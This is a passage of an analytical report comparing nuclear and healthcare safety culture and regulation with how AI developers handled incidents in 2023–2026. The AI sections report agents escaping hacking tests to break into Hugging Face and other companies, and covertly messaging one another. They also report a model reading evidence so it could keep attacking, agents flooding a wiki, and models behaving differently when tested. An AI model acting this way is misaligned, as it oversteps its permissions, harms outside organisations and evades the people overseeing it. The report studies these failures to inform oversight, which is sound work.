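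In an introduction to the English edition, the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that if the whole nation was at fault, no official or executive could be held accountable. They had a point. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox and at the Soviet RBMK plants had left similar warnings unresolved, so such failures are not unique to Japan. The commission's evidence about who told whom to do what is much more useful than the chairman's cultural explanation.

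TEPCO belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviewers had focused more on how people ran a plant than on whether its design could survive a flood. WANO widened its evaluations after the Fukushima accident. In 2012 Japan created a regulator separate from the industry ministry, and by July 2018 only nine of the country's 54 reactors had met the regulator's new standards.

### Fewer hours of inspection

American policy has recently moved towards lighter regulation. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with large majorities from both parties. It required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient and to add to its mission a commitment not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily. On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump went further with Executive Order 14300. He accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from extremely remote risks. He gave the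 agency until November 2026 to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and told it to reduce its staff and make its oversight of reactors less burdensome.

In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), Michael King, the NRC's most senior staff official, set out what this would mean for plants already running. The commissioners approved the plan in March. The table shows the yearly hours of baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site.

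| Area | Hours before | Hours after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| How the plant finds and fixes problems, checks on its indicators, and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The total falls by 38 per cent. At least two resident inspectors will stay at every plant, but fewer specialists will visit from the NRC's regional offices, and inspectors will do some of the work remotely.

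King mainly argues that plants have become safer while inspection has hardly changed. Baseline inspection took about 2,165 hours in 2000, only 7 per cent more than before the recent changes. Over the same period, annual accident precursors fell by about 60 per cent. Since 2020, plants have had roughly half as many scrams a year as in the system's first five years, although the number rose slightly in 2023 and 2024. Findings worse than green have been about 70 per cent rarer since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it rated security problems. The NRC (2026) quoted its chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the cuts "right-size our oversight program".

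Some of the old inspections do seem to have achieved little for the effort they took. Every two years, a team examined how well each plant found and corrected its own problems. Over ten years of inspections in this area, the NRC rated 12 findings as white, and the visiting teams discovered none of them. Resident inspectors had a better chance of noticing serious problems in their daily work. Large team inspections also kept a plant's engineers preparing documents when they might have been doing more for safety.

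Davis-Besse is the best argument against relying on good performance. Scrams and precursors show trouble that has already appeared, but the corrosion at Davis-Besse was growing while the NRC admired the plant. The number of inspection findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. It reached its lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic kept many inspectors away, and rose again when they returned. King's staff recognised this problem and gave more weight to scrams and precursors, which depend less on inspectors.

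The staff also acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, "some latent issues may be missed", and inspectors might be slower to notice the early causes of a decline. One of the smaller changes cuts the hours for reviewing corrosion by boric acid. This is less risky than it sounds, because the NRC has required much more thorough examinations of reactor lids since 2002, and most plants have replaced theirs with ones less likely to crack. Even so, the agency is relaxing the check partly because the problem it looks for has become rare, and the check itself may be the reason.

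### What counts as a finding

The NRC also raised the threshold for recording a finding, and this may matter as much as the hours. Under the new rule, a fault generally must have had an actual effect to be recorded, such as causing a scram or putting a safety system out of action. A fault that could only make the plant less reliable in future will count as minor. The company still has to correct it, but it will usually not appear in a public report.

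The old test left a lot to each inspector's judgement, and regions of the country had applied it very differently. The new one should be more consistent, but it removes many of the warnings that come before any harm. Hospitals and airlines spent decades persuading people to report such warnings. Today, an inspector who saw rust and acid on a reactor lid might have to show that the lid was already damaged before recording more than a minor problem.

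It also weakens the NRC's monitoring of safety culture. Inspectors attach culture labels to findings, so fewer findings will mean fewer labels, and a pattern will take longer to appear. King's paper acknowledges that this monitoring may suffer. The head of the NRC's Midwest region, which covers both Davis-Besse and Palisades, declined to concur with the paper, and the NRC has withheld from the public the text of a formal staff objection to the new threshold. What inspectors learned from the baseline programme at Palisades helped prompt the 2026 special inspection there. Resident inspectors will still look out for staff who are afraid to speak up, but with less help.

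The NRC's staff aim to finish reviewing the effects of the changes by December 2028. A review of whether the previous reform of engineering inspections had worked was due after January 2027, but the staff asked the commissioners to suspend it and review that reform's replacement later instead. The NRC will therefore cut those inspections a second time without having finished checking the results of the first cut.

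### Fewer staff and more rules to rewrite

The NRC is making these changes with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had lost a net total of about 500 staff in the two years to June, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given it new powers in 2024 to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 it had used neither. It had awarded only performance bonuses, totaling $335,000, to 18 people. Experienced staff matter particularly for spotting unfamiliar faults. The inspector at Davis-Besse, for example, saw the acid but had not learned why it was dangerous.

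The staff who remain are rewriting much of the rulebook. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, counted 27 sets of rule changes affecting 47 regulations. One would set fixed thresholds in place of the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. Supporters say that reducing tiny doses further costs more than any harm it prevents. Radiation experts disagree about whether such doses do any harm.

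Murray and Kaptur accepted that regulation should be efficient, but they doubted that anyone had worked out the combined effect of so many changes. They sent the NRC 17 questions and gave it 15 days to answer. The most useful question was what results would make the agency restore a requirement it had removed. King's paper gives a date for reviewing the inspection cuts but doesn't specify how many more scrams or precursors would lead the NRC to restore the inspection hours. The NRC would be wise to set those thresholds now, because after several years of savings it will be tempted to explain away bad results.

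Longstreth and colleagues favour a larger nuclear industry and think the NRC should license reactors faster. But they recommend narrow adjustments over sweeping change, partly because staff and companies take years to learn a new system. They also fear that support for nuclear power could collapse if the public stops trusting the regulator. The White House dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, which made it harder for the agency to show that it was still independent.

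The NRC differs greatly from the Japanese regulator of 2011. It published most of its staff's objections to its own plan, and it criticised Holtec publicly while the administration was eager to reopen Palisades. The comparison is still useful because regulatory capture in Japan did not require bribery. Officials there came to see the growth of nuclear power as part of their job, and worrying about unlikely disasters as an obstacle to it.

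### New companies outside INPO

Nieh has also defended the cuts by pointing to the industry's own safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's evaluations were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This argument is reasonable for existing plants, since every company that runs one belongs to INPO. But INPO's influence has always depended partly on the NRC, as Peach Bottom showed, so the NRC cannot safely treat INPO as a substitute for its own oversight.

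The argument does not work for many of the companies now designing reactors. The Department of Energy chose some of them for a pilot programme in which it authorises test reactors itself, without an NRC licence. By April 2026 only one of the nine companies taking part, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Four others either did not reply or did not say whether they would join.

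Their reluctance is partly reasonable. INPO developed its methods for large conventional plants, and several of these companies had little more than designs on paper. A small test reactor also contains much less radioactive material. INPO was in talks with many other newcomers, and insurers may eventually push the rest to join. But a startup racing its rivals to build a first reactor has not been through anything like Three Mile Island, and it could badly damage the older companies before it learns why they founded INPO.

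### Is AI's demand for electricity to blame?

Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies are a main cause of the push to loosen nuclear regulation. The companies want five to fifty more gigawatts by 2028, while a large reactor provides about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf say this mismatch has pressured regulators to drop established safety principles before anyone has tested alternatives. They also object to putting the public at greater risk to power private data centres. And they see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the firms that will build their reactors. Oklo's backers, for example, include Meta and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

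The administration has openly linked its nuclear policy to AI. The White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), Executive Order 14300, names artificial intelligence among the industries that nuclear energy could power. A companion order, the White House's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), lists a "global race to dominate in artificial intelligence" among the country's new challenges. Demand from data centres has also helped make it worthwhile to reopen closed plants and get more power out of old ones.

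AI is a less convincing explanation for the cut in inspections. Fewer inspections will hardly increase the output of a reactor that already runs more than 90 per cent of the time. Some supporters of the reforms want nuclear power for other reasons, such as reducing carbon emissions or competing with Russia and China. Electricity companies were also asking for lighter inspection long before they had data centres to supply. Domenici threatened the NRC's budget in 1998, less than three years after Galatis had asked the agency to act on Millstone.

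## How AI developers handle incidents and internal warnings, 2023–2026

When managers at Millstone dismissed George Galatis's concerns, he could go to an agency with the power to keep the plant closed. Employees of AI companies had no comparable agency to go to in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. Leike, who had jointly led its research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the demand that month, after journalists reported it.

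In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements that kept staff from speaking about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

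OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers AI safety concerns and retaliation, and tells employees to report a problem even if they are unsure whether it counts as misconduct. Outsiders can rarely see what happens to such reports, but several incidents in 2026 gave them a partial view.

### OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May. Agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving one another messages, and some had reached the internet without permission.

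On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team investigated, repaired the service and let the tests resume, but the leaders of that response did not know about the messages or understand what they meant. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company said publicly that its models were responsible.

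OpenAI disclosed the incident soon after it understood what had happened, but about eight weeks after its staff had seen the first signs. As with Bert Dunn's memo at Babcock & Wilcox, somebody inside the company noticed the danger, but nobody made sure that the right people dealt with it. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags misconduct, but it was not using it on these tests. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

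OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It has also written clearer rules about when staff must pass a concern upward, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default. As on the aircraft carriers, whether people follow it will depend partly on how managers treat someone who halts an expensive run over a false alarm.

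At first, other companies had little information to learn from. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account three days after the disclosure. On 26 August, OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

That month OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety staff among other teams may bring them closer to the work they oversee. But both the commission on Three Mile Island and the IAEA's advisers recommended a separate safety unit reporting to senior management, so that production managers could not easily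 overrule it.

### One testing firm and four developers

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic told the testing firm and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed anything.

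All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular said it notified the other developers in late July that the same problem had affected them.

Meta and Google were slower to tell the public. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company, after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Google confirmed on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google had known since the end of July but felt it did not have to disclose the hacks, according to The Irish Times'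 *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

Safety information still travelled much faster than it had among nuclear operators before Three Mile Island. Within about ten days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had found the fault and Irregular had told the other developers. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone. The weakness was that several leading AI companies had earlier relied on the same contractor, and apparently none had checked thoroughly enough that the test environment was sealed.

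Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that people mistook one supplier's faulty set-up for four companies losing control of their models. Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a flaw in how the model itself behaves).

In September Anthropic revised that explanation after its researchers replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue attacking. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records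 found no others as serious.

The faulty set-up made the incidents possible but doesn't fully explain them. The IAEA's advisers also had to revise their first account of Chernobyl, though in the opposite direction, shifting the emphasis from the operators towards the reactor's design. Companies should disclose incidents quickly, but they would be wise not to commit to a cause when they do.

Anthropic has since installed monitoring that can block a model's action during a test and alert a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also sets out what it asks of outside testers. They should:

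- keep the test cut off from the internet by default, and check this every time
- make sure that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a way around the rules
- tell the model what it must not touch
- watch the test as it runs, and end it if the model goes out of bounds

Other developers can copy these practices. Anthropic also published the record of its most worrying incident for researchers to study. It admitted that an earlier company-wide security effort had missed tests, especially those run by outsiders. It had also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, much as staff at Davis-Besse had a harmless explanation for the acid on the reactor lid.

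Meta and Google shared less that other developers could learn from. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how Meta decides when to test a model with weaker safeguards. Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes. Irregular said it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

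### The wiki that OpenAI did not mention

On 4 September, outside researchers reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that hardly anyone had edited for ten years. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks.

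According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by AI. This described the rules fairly but was a weak excuse, since the company had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for a standard. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, observed that the two episodes were very similar. Details of the first might have helped other companies recognise the same behaviour in their own agents.

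On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). This is the closest any of these incidents came to producing a regular reporting system, though OpenAI still decides what to publish.

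| Company | What happened | Who found it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected a break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Models entered three organisations' systems, the first in April | Anthropic, by searching its records | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
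| Meta | A model entered one company's systems | Irregular says it told developers in late July | Meta confirmed a press report on 5 August |
| OpenAI | Agents posted messages on a German wiki | OpenAI reportedly knew for weeks; outsiders found the posts | Researchers published on 4 September |
| Google | A model entered three companies' systems in May | Irregular told Google in late July | Google confirmed a press report on 18 September |

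### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The figure came from unnamed sources. It included both failed and successful attempts to get past safeguards, and some tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies.

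Developers run so many tests that even a low rate can produce a count this large. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where escaping was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Anthropic's wider search of its records suggests that break-ins at real organisations are a tiny share of the total, at least at that company.

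Most of these incidents are closer to near misses than to accidents, and they could provide valuable warnings if somebody sorted them well. The total is of little use for comparing companies, because there is no agreed standard for what to count and a company that monitors its models more closely will find more incidents. Similarly, the better-led wards in Amy Edmondson's study reported more drug errors.

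OpenAI told Mills that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It gave up some progress for safety, much as nuclear operators shut down a plant when they doubt that it is safe. But the pause was voluntary, and OpenAI will decide for itself when to end it.

### What the law requires

The 2024 letter said that the law did not cover its signatories' concerns. The law now covers some of them. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a detailed way to comply.

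| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but the duty to report serious incidents is law |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm |
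| Protection for staff who report concerns | Covers staff who work on assessing or managing the risks of critical incidents | No special provisions | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |
| Safety culture | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture" |

California defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially higher risk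 of catastrophe.

By that definition, Anthropic, Meta and Google probably did not have to report what happened in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's case came closer to meeting it because its agents worked around the company's controls for weeks, but lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived the company and how much they had raised the risk of catastrophe. The law is therefore weakest on precursor events, the ones nuclear operators and hospitals most needed to learn from. Hospitals often fail to report incidents even when their states require it, so a wider definition would not guarantee good information.

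SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report serious dangers anonymously and to give whoever made the report monthly updates on the company's response. That could have helped an engineer like Dunn, who waited more than a year for a decision. But the law's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing critical risks. The first person to notice a problem may be a researcher without those duties, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

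The EU code goes further on culture. It calls for signatories to let staff challenge decisions about risk and to avoid rewarding excessive risk-taking. Its signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and evidence that the company acts on reports. These resemble the questions that the IAEA's advisers wrote in 1991, and an official could check many of the answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. The code did not settle what to do about the wiki. It sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the episode fitted neither category well.

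### Sharing warnings between companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats to AI systems, and worrying new capabilities (for example in biological weapons or hacking).

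The exchanges are confidential, partly for the same reason as INPO's reports and partly because publishing a way around a safeguard could help someone use it. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging how well the arrangement works. All four developers in Irregular's tests belonged to the Forum. Members may have exchanged more in private, but Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's public disclosure. The Forum could not have passed on the warning signs from May, because OpenAI's leaders had not understood them.

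INPO circulated reports, and its evaluators also visited plants to check whether operators had acted on earlier warnings. Under the Forum's agreement, members receive information, but no inspectors check how they use it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, has also reviewed several of Anthropic's published reports on the risks from its models, with access to non-public material. These reviews are the best public example of outsiders checking a developer's safety claims. For an earlier report, METR (2026) examined five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged that they would not have told the public much more about the risk.

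METR has also criticized Anthropic's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. This finding did not imply that the danger was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report after the review, and published both its original and updated reviews with an account of the differences between them.

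In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought the company had revealed a good deal it did not have to, assuming it was not leaving out the worst.

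METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and cannot order it to change anything. Its reviews of these reports cover only one company, so they can't show whether Anthropic is better or worse than its rivals. But METR's access has grown. For its separate investigation of the four Claude incidents, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR for at least eight weeks. In October, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This arrangement resembles an INPO visit, except that METR publishes its conclusions.

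### Measuring safety culture at AI companies

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. A panel of experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade in the December 2025 edition, a C+. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well companies' published plans for managing risk match good practice elsewhere.

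These ratings can show whether a company has made a promise, and they put some pressure on companies that have not. They provide little evidence of what people do when acting on a safety concern could mean missing a deadline. In its July 2025 edition, the Institute found that OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI deserved credit for that, but readers could not have predicted from the policy that a warning sign would fail to reach the right leaders the following spring.

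Researchers have surveyed staff at hundreds of hospitals and nearly every American nuclear plant. No frontier AI developer appears to have published a comparable survey of its safety climate, although the EU code suggests that companies ask staff anonymously whether they feel able to speak up. Such a survey could reveal a department where people are afraid to raise concerns, as NRC interviews did at Palisades, but it could not prove that a company is safe.

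Developers could also publish how much time passed in each serious incident between the first sign staff noticed and the decision to act. In the Hugging Face incident, the delay was about eight weeks. Publishing these delays would be a more direct test than grading written policies, though a company could make its figures look better by failing to record early signs.

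## What AI developers can take from nuclear power and healthcare

People were proposing that AI developers copy the nuclear industry well before the break-ins of 2026. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) drew four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation, two industries where companies had improved safety by cooperating. They made five recommendations to industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two to national regulators. They argued that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' own expertise and money to address new risks without burdening the companies too much. But aviation and nuclear power also had regulators that could ground a plane or close a reactor.

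After the break-ins, Akhil Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) described the largest AI companies as hostages of one another, as Joseph Rees had described nuclear operators. Bhardwaj gives two reasons. If one company's model causes a disaster, the whole industry may lose the public's trust, so each company has a reason to make the others more careful. But if one company pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow. Nuclear operators founded INPO because they feared losing the public's trust. They had little reason to fear losing business to a reckless operator, since one in Ohio could not take customers from a careful one in Georgia.

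David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's layers of protection. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that because people will always make occasional mistakes, a company should make sure no single one can lead to disaster. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

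The Hugging Face break-in supports Robinson, because OpenAI had monitoring software that could have been a second layer but wasn't using it on those tests. Perrow would have warned that extra layers bring new faults and encourage risk-taking. Layers also help only if they fail for different reasons. At Fukushima, one wave flooded both the generators and the batteries. Robinson points out that AI models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, and might behave differently once in use. A model that did this could pass the developer's test, a second team's check and an outside audit, so the three together would give little more protection than one.

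### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it sets out for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

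1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

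The accord resembles INPO in relying on the industry to police itself, but it leaves out most of what INPO does.

| | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | One body for the whole industry, with visiting staff from other companies | A separate internal team and outside auditor for each company |
| Standards | Common to all plants | Companies will meet regularly to establish them |
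| Ratings | Every plant gets a grade, which all the chief executives hear | None |
| Who deals with bad findings | The chief executive, then the board if necessary | An independent board committee |
| Warnings from other companies' incidents | INPO analyses events and sends reports to every plant | No system for this |
| Training | INPO runs the accreditation of operator training | Not covered |
| Penalties | Higher insurance premiums, embarrassment before peers, and the NRC in the background | None |

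The accord is stronger than INPO in one respect, because the board routinely hears from the auditors. At Peach Bottom, INPO had criticised the plant for years before INPO's president took the concerns to the company's directors. The internal checking team also resembles the separate safety unit that Kemeny's commission recommended.

The outside auditor is the weakest of the four layers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises a similar idea, letting developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop around for a favourable credit rating, which pressured rating agencies to be lenient. Nuclear companies also pay for INPO, but a company that dislikes its grade cannot switch to a more lenient evaluator.

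Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the agreement only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide how much oversight they get. According to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026), the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

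In the accord's defence, INPO was also weaker in its first years, until senior executives gave it more authority. The accord's signatories also accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. But the NRC already oversaw INPO's members while their own scheme matured.

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), it grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The industry would provide most of the funding, so that the organisation could afford excellent staff and enough computing power. INPO used the same argument for paying its inspectors well.

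The companies are modelling their new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they first wanted federal oversight. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they then decided to go ahead without it, hoping to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Without federal oversight, the new body would lack much of what makes FINRA effective, and a developer that disliked its verdict could leave. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

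Smaller companies worry that safety rules will serve their largest competitors. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked whose interests the rules would protect. INPO rarely faced this complaint because its members mostly sold electricity in separate territories. Expensive tests could keep new companies out of the AI market even if nobody intended that. The founders could reduce this risk by publishing their standards and giving smaller developers and outsiders a real say, but they could not remove it, because the companies with the most dangerous models also have the most to gain from strict entry rules.

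Testing finished models would also cover less than INPO does. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests that developers or their contractors were running, so an examination just before release could have come too late. INPO's evaluators watch how people work, and the equivalent for AI would be to watch a team set up a dangerous test and respond to an alarm.

### Do AI companies share one another's fate?

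*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons or nuclear power. Critics point out that inspectors can't find software as easily as uranium, that AI changes much faster, and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that these differences can make a comparison more useful, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. INPO is suited to this kind of comparison because Rees and others worked out what it depended on.

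Nuclear power's safety culture depended most on companies believing that an accident at another company would ruin them too. AI companies only partly believe this. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, which suggests that each would like the others to be more careful. But a developer can also hope to win customers from a rival whose model has failed.

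In nuclear power, the law strengthened the companies' shared interest. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to help pay the rest, and can owe more than $100 million per reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear liability as one of several models for AI. If Congress made AI developers pay for one another's disasters in this way, each would have a direct financial reason to care about the least careful of them. The Act also caps what the industry has to pay, which would be less desirable to copy because it means the companies do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

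Nuclear operators also agreed on what they were trying to prevent. In 2023 David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, warned that safety cultures usually need such agreement and that AI lacks it. The disagreement has since become public. Robinson fears that AI agents could escape human control and conceivably wipe out humanity. Trump calls such warnings "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who signed the accord, says the prospect of AI destroying humanity is not based on science. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" and want developers to study how particular systems, and the organisations around them, injure people.

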